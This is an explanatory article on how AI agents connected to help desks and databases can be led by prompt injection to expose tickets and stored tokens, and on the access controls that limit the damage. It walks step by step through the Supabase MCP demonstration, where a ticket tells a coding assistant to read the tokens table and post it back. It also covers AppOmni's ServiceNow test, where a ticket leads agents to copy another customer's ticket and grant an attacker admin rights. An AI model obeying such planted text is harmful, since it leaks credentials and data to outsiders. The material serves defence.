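# How AI agents expose support tickets and integration tokens, and the access controls that limit the damage

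## Agents, tools and permissions

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, letting it call tools and act on their results. A tool is a function the program gives the model, such as reading a support ticket, querying a database or sending an email. Companies connect agents to help desks, customer databases and other services so that the agents can look up and change records. Each service accepts the agent's requests because they carry a credential. How much an agent can expose depends largely on what its credentials permit. It also depends on who can add text to the model's input, since the model may follow a stranger's instructions as readily as its user's.

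### One request through the loop

A support manager might type "summarise today's tickets" into an assistant connected to the company's help desk. A ticket is the record of one request to a support or IT desk. The program behind the assistant combines the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the manager's sentence into a single block of text. The model responds with more text, in this case a structured proposal to run a tool, such as "search tickets" with today's date as its input.

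At this point the model has only written the name of a function and some inputs. It has no connection to the help desk, so an ordinary program sends the query there with a stored credential. The help desk checks the credential and returns the matching tickets. The program adds them to the model's input and runs the model again. If one ticket refers to an older thread, the model may propose a second call to fetch it. The loop ends when the model produces a summary instead of another tool call.

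*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines the field as models that act for people by repeatedly calling tools. In its example, a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails and save a summary to a file. Even this small task needs separate tools to search, retrieve and write.

Many companies make these connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools and data to agents. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026), and by July 2026 the project counted close to half a billion downloads of its main software kits each month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An MCP server is the program that offers a service's tools, and the host is the application that runs the model. The host requests each server's tools, which come with a name, a description and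 an input format, and merges them into one list for the model (Model Context Protocol, 2026). When the model proposes a call, the host intercepts it, routes it to the right server and passes the result back.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires servers to implement access controls, but it only recommends that a person be able to refuse a tool call. It leaves each application to manage the text that tools return. Connecting through MCP therefore adds no separation between the manager's request and the contents of a ticket.

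### Why tickets are both sensitive and untrusted

Customers describe their problems in support tickets and attach log files, screenshots, account numbers and sometimes the password or key that has stopped working. Staff add internal notes. Over the years, a help desk collects secrets that nobody planned to store there. Tickets may also be stored alongside more valuable data. In *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) described a demonstration against the database service Supabase in which one database held both customers' messages and a table of integration tokens, the stored credentials that let one service act in another.

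Almost anyone can write a support ticket, since many companies accept them by email or through a public form from people they have never dealt with. The company therefore has to keep tickets confidential while also treating their contents as untrusted. A support worker will recognise a ticket asking for another customer's password as an odd request from a stranger, but a model has much less context for judging it.

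### Prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when a model follows an instruction placed in material it reads. For example, one of today's tickets might end with a line telling the assistant to look up the account's administrator password and post it as a reply. The manager did not ask for this, but the model receives the line in the same block of text as the manager's request and may propose the tool calls to carry it out.

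Willison coined the term in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programs use the SQL language to give commands to a database. If a website pastes a visitor's input into such a command, the visitor can type something that the database runs as a command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the visitor's input separately, so the database never treats the input as a command.

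Language models have no equivalent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that the analogy therefore misleads security staff. A model processes its whole input as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts what comes next. Nothing inside it separates instructions from data. Developers can train a model to give priority to certain instructions, label outside material, or try to detect attacks, and these measures make attacks less likely to succeed. In David C's view, they try to impose a distinction that the technology does not make, and there may never be a complete fix.

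Another difficulty is that agents often need to follow instructions they come across. A tool's description, for example, is an outside instruction that an agent needs in order to use the tool. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that starts to summarise one entry in a bug tracker, finds that it depends on another, and decides to summarise both. The user would probably be pleased. This differs from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but current agents have trouble establishing an instruction's source.

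### What the help desk checks

The injected line would do little harm if the help desk rejected the calls it prompted. Usually the help desk has no basis for rejecting them, because of the difference between authentication and authorisation. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorising as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is the entity that holds permissions and is accountable for their use.

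An agent often signs in through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. When the summary assistant sends its query, the credential authenticates that account, and the help desk authorises the query because the account may read every ticket. Both checks work as designed, but neither verifies who wrote the sentence that led to the call, and a call the attacker wanted looks the same as one the manager wanted.

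The credential is commonly an API key or an OAuth token. An API key is a long secret string that a service issues to a program or account. The program sends it with every request, and it typically keeps working until someone revokes it. OAuth is a standard way to give an application limited access without sharing a password. The user signs in at the service and approves the application's request, and the service issues a token, which can have an expiry time and a scope that defines which actions or data it covers. Model Context Protocol connections to remote servers can use either, though the documentation recommends OAuth. In most systems, anyone who has the key or token can use it, so a thief who steals it gets the same access as the agent.

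### The confused deputy

Security engineers called this pattern the "confused deputy" long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy (1988) told what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the operators gave it permission to write files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output.

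The company's billing records were also in SYSX. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The user had no right to access that file, but the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, so the operating system let the compiler open it, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and rejected them. The compiler could not refuse every file in another directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not refuse every file in SYSX either, since some users had legitimate access to files there. Checking for the billing file by name would have left the other sensitive files exposed. The underlying problem was that the compiler ran with the authority of both the user who started it and the operators who installed it, and had no way to specify which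 authority it was using for a given file. A program is called a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority induces it to use that authority for them.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would pass the program a capability for the output file, and a user without rights to the billing records would have no capability for them.

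An agent that reads tickets is in much the same position as the compiler. It acts with the company's credential, and part of its input comes from people with no rights in the help desk. The agent's case is worse, though, because it is harder to fix. Tymshare could change the compiler to name the authority behind each request, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" because no change to the prompt reliably makes it separate the company's instructions from outsiders' text. Designers should therefore assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct use of the agent's tools, and judge the risk by the worst those tools could do.

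### Least privilege

That assumption relies heavily on least privilege, the old rule that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among their design principles. An agent that summarises today's tickets needs to read them, but it does not need to edit them, send email or look at the table where the company keeps its tokens.

A developer can work out in advance which permissions conventional software needs, because the program does a fixed set of things. An agent's task isn't known until a user types it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to add a comment to a bug report saying the work is finished. The agent needs to open that report and comment on it, and should have access to nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the same report, the agent no longer needs write access.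 A company that gives its agent one fixed set of permissions has to cover every task it expects, so the agent has more access than it needs for almost any single task.

David C passes on a stricter version from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is attractive but awkward to apply. If it were applied literally to the summary, the agent would read the first ticket and then be able to see only what that customer may see, so it could not open the second.

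### The lethal trifecta and excessive agency

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) provides a common checklist for judging whether an agent's combination of tools is dangerous. An attacker can steal data when an agent has all three of these capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent that can load an image from a web address, or show a user a link to click, has the third capability because it can pass data out inside the address. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such attacks since April 2023, and reports that vendors mostly fixed them by closing the channel through which the data left. MCP makes it easy for a company to assemble its own set of tools, but the company then has no vendor to close that channel for it.

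The trifecta covers data theft but not other harmful actions. An agent can delete records or issue a refund because of instructions in a ticket, without any private data leaving the company. It also doesn't cover an agent that deletes the wrong records by mistake.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, uses "excessive agency" for the weakness that allows damaging actions when a model's output is wrong, whether through manipulation or error. Its entry *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces the weakness to three causes. An agent has too much functionality if, say, it only needs to read documents but its tool can also delete them. It has too much permission if a tool meant for reading connects to the database with an account that can also write, or if a tool that serves one user connects with an account that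 can open everyone's files. It has too much autonomy if it carries out high-impact actions, such as deletions, with no independent check. OWASP also advises companies to put authorisation in the systems that receive the requests rather than leave it to the model.

OWASP (2026) issued a new edition of the list in August 2026. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, with the same causes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Prompt injection stayed first, although it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes the low count to teams working hard to block injection, so that few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but a low count cannot confirm it. The first-place ranking is better read as practitioners' judgement than as a measure of harm so far.

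OWASP's causes also leave a gap, because they compare each tool and permission with the agent's purpose. Suppose the manager's assistant also emails a weekly summary to contacts at client companies. It now needs to read every client's tickets and send mail outside the company, so neither its functions nor its permissions are excessive. Yet it has all the elements of the trifecta, and one hostile ticket could cause it to send one client's details to another. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes this as harm that arises only from a combination of authorised actions. Of OWASP's three headings, only autonomy applies here, and it calls for a person to read each email before it goes out.

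## How a support ticket made an agent reveal stored tokens

In mid-2025 the AI security company General Analysis demonstrated that an outsider could obtain a company's stored tokens by writing a support ticket. When a developer asked a coding assistant to list the latest tickets, the assistant followed an instruction in one of them. The attacker needed neither a stolen password nor a bug in the database. General Analysis staged the attack on a simulated support system, using ordinary commercial products.

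### The setup

The support system used Supabase, which is built on the open-source database Postgres. Tansive's *Runtime Defense Against Prompt Injection in Supabase MCP*, a post by a developer who later built a defence, describes the three tables involved. `support_tickets` held the tickets, `support_messages` held the messages in each ticket's thread, and `integration_tokens` held API keys that customers should never see.

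The developer in the demonstration worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and had connected it to Supabase's MCP server. The server's `execute_sql` tool runs whatever SQL the model generates. Supabase designed the server for people building and testing applications, and it runs with the developer's own permissions.

Every Postgres query runs with the permissions of a role. A typical Supabase application uses a restricted role for requests from customers and service_role for the company's own trusted code. Cursor's queries ran as service_role, which can read and change every table and is exempt from row-level security, the rules that decide which rows a role may read or change.

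The attacker had only a customer's access, which meant writing in one ticket's thread and reading the replies there.

### From the ticket to the tokens

The attacker posts a message in the thread under a heading that marks it as important instructions for the Cursor assistant. In it, the attacker tells the assistant to read the whole tokens table and add the contents to the ticket as a new message. This version includes the table's name, which the attacker must have known or guessed. An attacker who didn't know the name could probably have told the assistant to look it up, since the server also has a tool that lists all the tables.

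The attacker's message reaches the model only when the developer asks Cursor for the latest support tickets. The model writes a query, Cursor passes it to the MCP server, and the database returns the tickets, including the attacker's message. The model follows the instructions in that message and writes a second query for every row of the tokens table. Postgres returns the tokens because service_role is allowed to read that table.

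The model then proposes a third query, which inserts the tokens into the messages table as a new message. When the attacker reloads the ticket page, the tokens appear as the latest message. According to Tansive, the attacker could then delete the message, so staff who opened the thread later would see nothing odd.

Cursor and most similar programs ask the user to approve each tool call, so an attentive developer could have refused the second or third query. Supabase recommends keeping this setting on, but warns that users tire of approving calls and that part of a call may be off screen.

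Willison pointed out that most attacks of this kind rely on a user having connected several MCP servers that together provide the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Supabase's server provided all three by itself. Its `execute_sql` tool alone was enough, because the agent used it to read the hostile message, fetch the tokens and post the reply.

### Where one change would have stopped it

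Each step depended on a permission that somebody could have withheld.

| Step | Permission that made it possible | Single change that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's text reaches the model | The agent's role may read customers' messages | Give the role no access to the messages table |
| The agent reads the tokens | The role may read every table | Give the role no access to the tokens table |
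| The agent posts the tokens in the thread | The role may add rows to the messages table | Turn on the server's read-only mode |
| The attacker reads the post | Customers may read replies to their own tickets | Hold new replies until a member of staff releases them |

Blocking the messages table would have prevented the developer from reviewing what customers had written, and holding replies would slow down the help desk for everyone. Blocking the tokens table would not have disrupted this developer's work, because listing tickets does not require that table.

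Tansive is an open-source program that checks an agent's tool calls against a company's rules, and its developer used it to replay the attack under different sets of permissions. In a session for application developers, the agent could use every table except the one holding the tokens, so Tansive rejected its query for them. In a session for operations engineers, the agent could fetch the tokens but could not read customers' messages, so a hostile ticket could not reach it. The developer acknowledges that ordinary Postgres roles could do the same for Supabase. They would probably be more reliable, because a filter that parses SQL has to recognise every way a query can reach a table, whereas the database checks a role's permissions on the table itself.

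The same replay included a session for support engineers that could read and write only the two support tables. This restriction protects the tokens, but an attacker could still inject an instruction for the agent to copy other customers' messages into the attacker's thread. Preventing that requires limiting which rows the agent can read, not just which tables.

### What read-only mode leaves open

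With read-only mode on, the MCP server runs every query as a Postgres user that cannot write, so the insertion into the messages table would have failed and the tokens would not have appeared in the ticket. Willison said this setting removes one part of the trifecta, but he still saw enormous risk in connecting a read-only server to a database.

The risk remains because the second query only reads the tokens table, so the read-only setting allows it and the tokens enter the model's input as before. The model can then put them into a call to any other tool it has. If the developer has also connected a server that sends email or posts comments on a public code repository, an attacker can use the injected text to instruct the model to send the tokens through that server instead. Supabase's server cannot prevent this because its read-only setting applies only to its own tools.

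Read-only mode is therefore enough on its own only when the agent has no other way to send data out. A coding assistant rarely meets that condition because it usually has tools to fetch web pages or run commands, and developers add more as they need them.

### The dispute over row-level security

General Analysis wrote that service_role bypasses all row-level security. Supabase replied that MCP does not bypass these protections, which "remain fully enforced". Both statements describe the same setup, although they sound incompatible.

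A developer writes row-level rules for a table, and Postgres applies them according to the role that runs each query. When a customer opened a ticket in the demonstration, Postgres returned only what that customer was allowed to see. When Cursor sent a query as service_role, Postgres did not apply the rules because that role is exempt. The rules were still on, and the MCP server had not circumvented them. Supabase acknowledged this when it added that a server may run with higher privilege, "as was this case".

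General Analysis's wording is more useful to a company trying to work out whether its tokens are safe. The row-level security (RLS) rules never applied to the agent in the demonstration. Supabase's reply, however, also warns that an assistant may expose data "even though RLS is still applied", and a reader could easily conclude that the rules had applied to the agent and failed. The demonstration is evidence that carefully written rules do not help when the agent connects with a role they do not cover, not that row-level security is weak.

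### Supabase's reply

Supabase published its full response, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*, on 16 September 2025. The author admits to initially wanting to dispute the test's setup, since no security team would have approved it, but reconsidered because many of Supabase's users have no security team. These users build applications by prompting a model, often alone, and develop directly on the production database, which serves real customers.

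In the post, Supabase corrected what it saw as errors. It published the MCP server's code but did not host the server at that time; developers or other companies ran it. Supabase also argued that any tool that lets a model repeatedly query private data has the same weakness, not just MCP, and pointed to documented problems with other products, including GitHub's MCP server.

Supabase also said that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because the queries that extract the data use a valid credential, and the attacker may be able to delete the message afterwards. To discover a leak, a company would need a log of the agent's queries and a reason to read it. Supabase recommends logging every query made through MCP.

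Supabase had also tried to make the model harder to fool. The server now wraps query results in a warning not to follow commands inside the data. Supabase tested the warning on less capable models, which it reasoned would fall for injections more readily, and checked that they did not carry out the attack. It also experimented with separate models that look for dangerous content. Testing on weaker models is a sensible precaution, but the tests cover only the attacks that somebody thought to include, and an attacker can keep rewording the ticket until something works.

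Supabase reached much the same conclusion. Under the heading "Where We Got It Wrong", it reported that these measures had reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, and that guardrails alone were not enough. Its main advice to developers was never to connect an agent directly to production data, and to use a development database or a copy with personal details disguised or removed. For companies that run the whole system, including the model, it recommended CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted data away from the model that decides what to do.

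A development database offers strong protection if it contains only made-up data, because there are no real tokens to steal. The protection is much weaker if a developer copies production data into it, since the copy includes the real tokens and possibly the hostile ticket.

### The server's settings today

On 3 October 2025, less than three weeks after that post, Supabase (2025) launched a hosted version of the server. Developers could now connect an agent by entering a web address and signing in through a browser. The sign-in granted the agent either all permissions or none. Supabase called this less than ideal and promised to change it.

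The hosted server's defaults are still broad. A developer who enters the basic address with no options gives the agent read and write access to every project in the organisation, with every tool group on except file storage. Supabase recommends read-only mode and a limit to one project "by default", but each takes effect only when the address includes it. According to Supabase's instructions, addresses copied from its dashboard or documentation come with the options filled in. However, the sample address in Snap's *Supabase MCP Server*, a copy of the documentation that the maker of Snapchat publishes for its own cloud service, lists the tool groups but sets neither read-only mode nor a project. In July 2025, the sample configuration that Willison quoted had both turned on.

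Someone who follows all the recommendations would stop the demonstration as General Analysis staged it, because read-only mode blocks the final step. It is less clear that any of the settings would keep the agent from reading the tokens:

- The limit to one project does not help, since the tickets and the tokens are in the same project.
- Tool groups, which Supabase calls feature groups, let a developer hide whole sets of tools from the model. The tool that reads tickets is `execute_sql`, though, and it reads the tokens just as well.
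- A newer feature pauses the agent and asks the user to confirm SQL that the server classifies as destructive. Reading a table destroys nothing, and neither does adding a message to a thread, so the attack would probably have raised no warning. Snap's copy also cautions that some clients answer these prompts automatically.

The largest change since the demonstration is that developers can now limit what a token for Supabase itself can do. Before August 2026, a personal access token, which a developer creates for scripts and automated tools, could do anything the developer's account could do. On 10 August, Supabase (2026) began giving a small group of users scoped tokens, which they could limit to chosen projects and permissions. Those tokens did not yet work with the MCP server, so anyone who needed a token for an agent still had to create one with full access. Supabase (2026) made scoped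 tokens available to everyone on 6 October and added support for the MCP server.

Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens* lists the permission that each MCP tool requires. For example, deploying a function requires write access to functions, and changing the database's structure requires write access to migrations. If an agent's token lacks the required permission, Supabase's own systems refuse the call regardless of the model's output, which is an improvement over relying on warnings in the model's input.

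But `execute_sql` requires only read access to "Database", which covers the whole database, and no permission on the list is limited to a single table. In September 2025 Supabase said it was working on tokens with both "tool-level and data-level" permissions, but so far only the tool-level permissions clearly exist. A company that wants its agent to read tickets but not stored tokens still has to restrict access inside Postgres or keep those tokens in another project.

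Older tokens are also a problem because Supabase did not revoke them when it introduced scoped tokens. Each keeps working until it expires or its owner deletes it. New tokens created in the dashboard are scoped by default, but developers can still choose full access, and the normal browser login for Supabase's command-line program also creates a full-access token. A full-access token can reach projects that the account joins later, so one that a developer made for a test a year ago could open a customer database that the company set up this morning.

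Agents that connect through the browser do not use these tokens. In August, Supabase (2026) introduced centrally managed sign-in for Anthropic's Claude for companies on its larger plans. Each query runs with the permissions of the employee using Claude, so the agent cannot exceed that employee's access. This would not have changed much in the demonstration if, as seems likely, the developer was allowed to read the tokens table.

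Supabase publishes a second MCP server for companies that want to connect their own users to an application. Supabase built it on PostgREST, which offers a Postgres database as a web service, with the stated aim of reusing a company's existing permissions and row-level rules. An agent that signs in this way as an ordinary user is subject to the rules that service_role bypasses, so this server suits a support assistant better than the main one, which is a tool for developers.

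### How the advice on production data changed

Supabase has softened its position on production data. In late 2025, it advised developers not to connect the server to production, with no exceptions. An earlier 2026 version of its documentation still gave that advice and described the server as designed only for development and testing, but mentioned read-only mode as a fallback for anyone who had to use real data.

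The newer text in Snap's copy, headed "Protect production data", allows a connection to a production project when the task needs evidence from production. It requires the developer to limit the server to that project, turn on read-only mode, restrict the tool groups and use the narrowest query that can answer the question.

A likely reason is that Supabase now promotes a use that depends on production access. In September 2026 Supabase announced prepared prompts for agents that watch a live project. One runs every hour and checks error rates and database load. Supabase gives it a tool for querying logs and a read-only `execute_sql`, both limited to one project. Nobody is present to approve each call, so the documentation tells developers to approve in advance only the read-only tools the routine needs. If a fix requires a write, the agent has to stop and recommend the fix to a person.

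The new advice is more realistic than the old, because many users had no separate development database, but it is also less safe. A monitoring agent has no reason to open customers' tickets, but its SQL tool can open them, and logs may also contain text that outsiders sent to the application. The narrow query is the weakest of the four conditions because the model writes the queries. Even if a developer asks for narrow queries, an injected instruction could lead the model to write wide ones, and read-only mode would allow them.

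### Other database servers

Some database servers have more conventional faults than the one General Analysis exploited. In 2026, researchers at the network and security company Akamai described vulnerabilities in MCP servers for Apache Doris, Apache Pinot and Alibaba's database service, including SQL injection and missing authentication. The flaw in the Pinot server received the maximum severity score of 10. An attacker who can reach a server with no authentication does not need to trick a model. Developers can fix these faults by checking inputs and requiring a sign-in, but those fixes would not have affected General Analysis's attack, because every query in it came from a signed-in developer's assistant.

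## Whose permissions an agent uses

In the Supabase demonstration, the assistant could read the stored tokens because it queried the database with a role that had access to every table. A company that connects an agent to a service has to choose whose permissions the agent uses. It can give the agent a service account, let it use the permissions of whoever starts the task, or give it its own identity with only some of that person's permissions. This choice largely determines which records an attacker can reach through a hostile ticket, and it also determines what an investigator will find in the audit log, the service's record of who did what.

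### A shared service account

A service account is the easiest to set up, because one stored credential works for every employee and every task. But an attacker who puts malicious instructions in a ticket can use the agent to reach everything the account can read, often the whole help desk, no matter which employee asked the agent to read the ticket. Employees can also use the agent to get around their own access limits, for example by asking it about personnel tickets they are not allowed to open.

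The log records the service account on every line. An investigator can see that the account opened a ticket at 10:14, but not which employee made the request. If several agents share the account, the log doesn't identify the agent either. A company can partly make up for this by recording the requests sent to each agent and matching their times to the log.

ServiceNow, whose software many large companies use to run their IT help desks, calls its version of this an "AI user". An AI user has a fixed set of roles, which are named bundles of permissions. According to ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents*, an agent that runs as an AI user gets all of that account's roles, and administrators can use such an account to give the agent elevated access. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, recommends AI users for agents that need greater or different permissions than the people using them have. A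 plausible example is an agent that resets passwords, since ordinary employees cannot do this themselves.

ServiceNow separately controls who may start an agent, using access control lists. These lists do not govern what the agent does once it is running, but ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* warns that customers often assume they do. On new ServiceNow systems, no one can start an agent until an administrator grants access, but customers who upgrade an older system have to opt in to that setting.

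### The permissions of the person who starts the task

An agent can instead inherit the rights of the person using it. ServiceNow does this by default and calls it running as a "dynamic user". Employees then can't use the agent to open records they couldn't open themselves, and an attacker who plants a hostile ticket can reach only what the person who started the task can open. That may range from very little for a new employee to nearly everything for an administrator.

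In FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, points out that a log can show an employee's account entering a system without showing whether the employee or an agent was using it. The agent may also have taken a route the employee did not expect.

Greatwood has products to sell, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) shares its concern. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns that an agent running under a user's account can impersonate the user. The organisation then loses non-repudiation, the ability to prove that a particular party took an action. If the agent leaks a record, the employee whose account it used could have trouble showing that the agent was responsible.

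### A separate identity for the agent

NIST favours giving the agent its own identifier, credential and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. The service then checks both the agent and its operator before allowing an action. Typically, the agent exchanges proof of the user's sign-in for a token that names both the agent and the user and grants only some of the user's permissions.

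Some products already work in a similar way. GitLab, which makes software for developing and releasing code, uses a "composite identity" to trace each action to both the agent and the person who triggered it. Workday's *Agent Security* describes a "delegate mode" in which an agent acts on behalf of a user.

If the service enforces both the agent's and the user's permissions, a malicious ticket can lead the agent only to records that both may open. An agent without access to personnel tickets doesn't gain it when an administrator uses the agent. The log entry also records which agent acted for which person.

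Even this log does not identify who wrote the instruction. It may show that the administrator's agent copied one ticket into another, but not that a sentence in a ticket caused the copying. To record the cause, the company would have to track where each piece of the model's input came from. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper, lists this kind of tracking among the areas a planned project could explore.

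### AppOmni's test of two tickets

Aaron Costello tested what happens when an agent inherits an administrator's permissions and reads a hostile ticket. Costello was then chief of security research at AppOmni, which sells security monitoring for business software. The test used Now Assist, ServiceNow's set of AI features, which includes agents.

Costello set up two built-in ServiceNow agents in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One, for categorising tickets, could read and summarise a ticket's fields. The other, for managing records, could read, create and update records, including tickets, in any table derived from ServiceNow's general task table. Costello also created a low-privileged user who could file tickets but not read other people's.

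As the low-privileged user, Costello filed ticket INC0000002 with instructions in its description for any agent that read it. According to the instructions, the agent could complete its task only by reading the description of another ticket, INC0000001, and copying it into this one, after which it could continue its original job. If it could not do this alone, it could look for other agents to help. The low-privileged user had no permission to open INC0000001, and ServiceNow's prompt-injection protection was on throughout the test.

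The administrator then had the categorising agent work on INC0000002. The agent followed the planted instructions, but copying the text required changing a record, which was the record-management agent's job. ServiceNow's orchestration software found that agent and passed the work to it. The record-management agent then copied the description of INC0000001 into INC0000002, where the low-privileged user could read it.

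ServiceNow's permission checks did not prevent any of this because the agents ran with the permissions of the administrator, who was allowed to read INC0000001 and edit INC0000002. This is another confused deputy problem, but in this case one agent recruited another.

Costello calls this second-order prompt injection because the attacker never addresses the agent directly. With more complex instructions, Costello got an agent to give the attacker's account the administrator role. On a system that could send email, agents could also email the contents of records outside the company. Costello gives no success rate, so the test shows only that the attack can work.

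### The default settings and ServiceNow's response

Three default settings let the agents find each other. The language model had to support "agent discovery", and both models available to customers at the time did. The agents had to be on the same team, and ServiceNow automatically put agents on the same team if they were published to the same channel. Each agent also had to be marked as discoverable, which ServiceNow did when a customer published it. According to AppOmni, most administrators don't know about the software that matches agents to tasks.

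These defaults make it hard to apply least privilege to one agent at a time. With discovery on, the damage an agent can do depends on the tools of every agent in its team. An administrator who saw that the categorising agent only reads and summarises could reasonably but wrongly conclude that it was safe to point at customers' tickets. Costello therefore recommends small teams, each with only the agents that one task needs, and human approval for powerful tools, since the attack succeeds only when the tools run without approval.

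ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to make the settings clearer. CyberScoop's January 2026 article *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* also reports that ServiceNow confirmed these were deliberate design choices.

ServiceNow has a point that there was no bug to fix, since agent discovery exists so that agents can hand work to each other, and the administrator was entitled to do everything the agents did. The defaults are still poor, because a customer who accepts them gets a team of agents that nobody deliberately put together, with the full authority of whoever uses it.

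ServiceNow has since moved away from full inheritance. In December 2025 it released role masking, which lets an administrator list the roles an agent may inherit. Chen describes it as a required part of setting up an agent. ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* now warns that agents may have excessive access if they inherit all of a user's roles.

### When inherited permissions help

A common recommendation is that agents inherit the user's permissions. One defence in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them maintained by the research organisation MITRE, is for tools to inherit access controls from the user or the agent that invokes them. MITRE expects this can limit an attacker's access to sensitive data, according to the entry reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *AI Agent Tools*.

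Inheriting the user's permissions works well when the attacker uses the agent directly. If Costello's low-privileged user had typed the same instructions into a chat with an agent, the agent would have run with that user's permissions, and ServiceNow would have blocked access to INC0000001. But in the test, the attacker wrote the ticket and the administrator started the agent, so the agent inherited permissions that the attacker lacked.

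Help desks usually work this way. PromptRiskDB's page also lists a June 2025 demonstration by the security company Cato Networks on another help desk product, Jira Service Management. There too, an outsider's ticket contained the instructions, and an employee's agent had the access needed to carry them out.

MITRE's wording also allows tools to inherit the agent's permissions instead of the user's. That helps only if the agent's permissions are narrow, but the record-management agent could change any ticket. Some agents also have no user to inherit from. In another case on the same page, the security company Zenity built a customer service agent that monitors an inbox and acts on whatever arrives. Unless its rights depend on who sent each email, such an agent will probably need some kind of service account.

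### Taking the intersection

A stricter rule allows an action only if it falls within four sets of permissions at once:

effective permission = agent ∩ user ∩ task ∩ everyone who will see the output

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between sets. Each item in a set is one action on one record, such as "read INC0000001". The last set limits reading to records that every recipient may open, because anyone who sees a summary of a record has in effect read part of it.

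With role masking, ServiceNow lets the agent use only roles that the user holds and the administrator has approved. The task limit applies least privilege by giving the agent only the access that a single request needs, as Greatwood recommends in FedScoop.

*When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) argues for checking recipients, using an example from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body. A chief financial officer adds an agent to a shared Slack channel, where it uses the officer's credentials. When a junior analyst asks about the quarter's compensation budget, the agent opens the executive salary schedules, which the officer is allowed to read, and posts an answer that reveals the chief executive's pay to the whole channel.

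Suppose the administrator in Costello's test asked for a summary of INC0000002:

| | Read INC0000002 | Read INC0000001 | Change the description of INC0000002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents (the team's combined tools) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User (the administrator) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Task (summarise INC0000002) | Yes | No | No |
| Everyone who will see the output (including the attacker, if it goes into INC0000002) | Yes | No | Does not apply |
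| Result | Allowed | Refused | Refused |

Limiting the agent to roles it shares with the user would not have protected INC0000001. ServiceNow's masks restrict roles, not individual records, so a role that lets an agent read one ticket will often let it read INC0000001 too. A mask could still have stopped the copying by leaving out any role that can edit tickets. Leaving out the administrator role should also have prevented Costello's agent from promoting the attacker's account.

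The task limit is more useful here, but only if ordinary software sets it before the model reads the ticket. Costello planted text stating that the agent had to read INC0000001 to complete its task. If the model can determine which records the task requires, an attacker can get it to include another one.

A broader request weakens the task limit. If the administrator asks for a summary of today's tickets and both tickets arrived today, the task includes INC0000001, and only the check on recipients can protect it. Kolhe wants the system to make that check before retrieving anything, so that forbidden data never enters the model's input. But at that point the administrator is the only recipient and is allowed to read both tickets. The attacker becomes a recipient later, when the agent proposes to write in INC0000002. The system therefore has to refuse any write that would add readers, or track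 what the model has read and check the recipients again before the write.

A chain of agents can also run without checking the permissions of the person who started it. In ServiceNow, a workflow that runs as an AI user can start an agent that has a role mask. ServiceNow then compares the mask with the AI user's roles, not those of the employee who started the workflow. If the AI user has broad access, an employee with very little access can trigger an agent that reads far more than the employee could.

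### What the stricter rule costs

The rule blocks a lot of useful work. Support engineers often solve one customer's problem by looking at another customer's ticket about the same fault. An agent that replies to customers could not do this, even if its answer revealed nothing about the other customer. In a shared channel, the member with the least access sets the limit for everyone, so adding one contractor could make the agent nearly useless to a finance team. An agent that resets passwords could not work, because its users lack the permission it needs. A company would have to make exceptions, each of which would bring back some of the risk of a service account.

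The rule also requires accurate permissions for every person and every record, across all the services the agent can reach. Kolhe, who works for the identity company Okta, describes software that can compute the overlap in milliseconds but acknowledges that wrong permissions will produce wrong answers. Keeping permissions accurate is probably harder than computing the overlap, since employees tend to accumulate access as they change roles. Recipients also change, so someone who joins a channel next month may be able to read answers the agent posted today.

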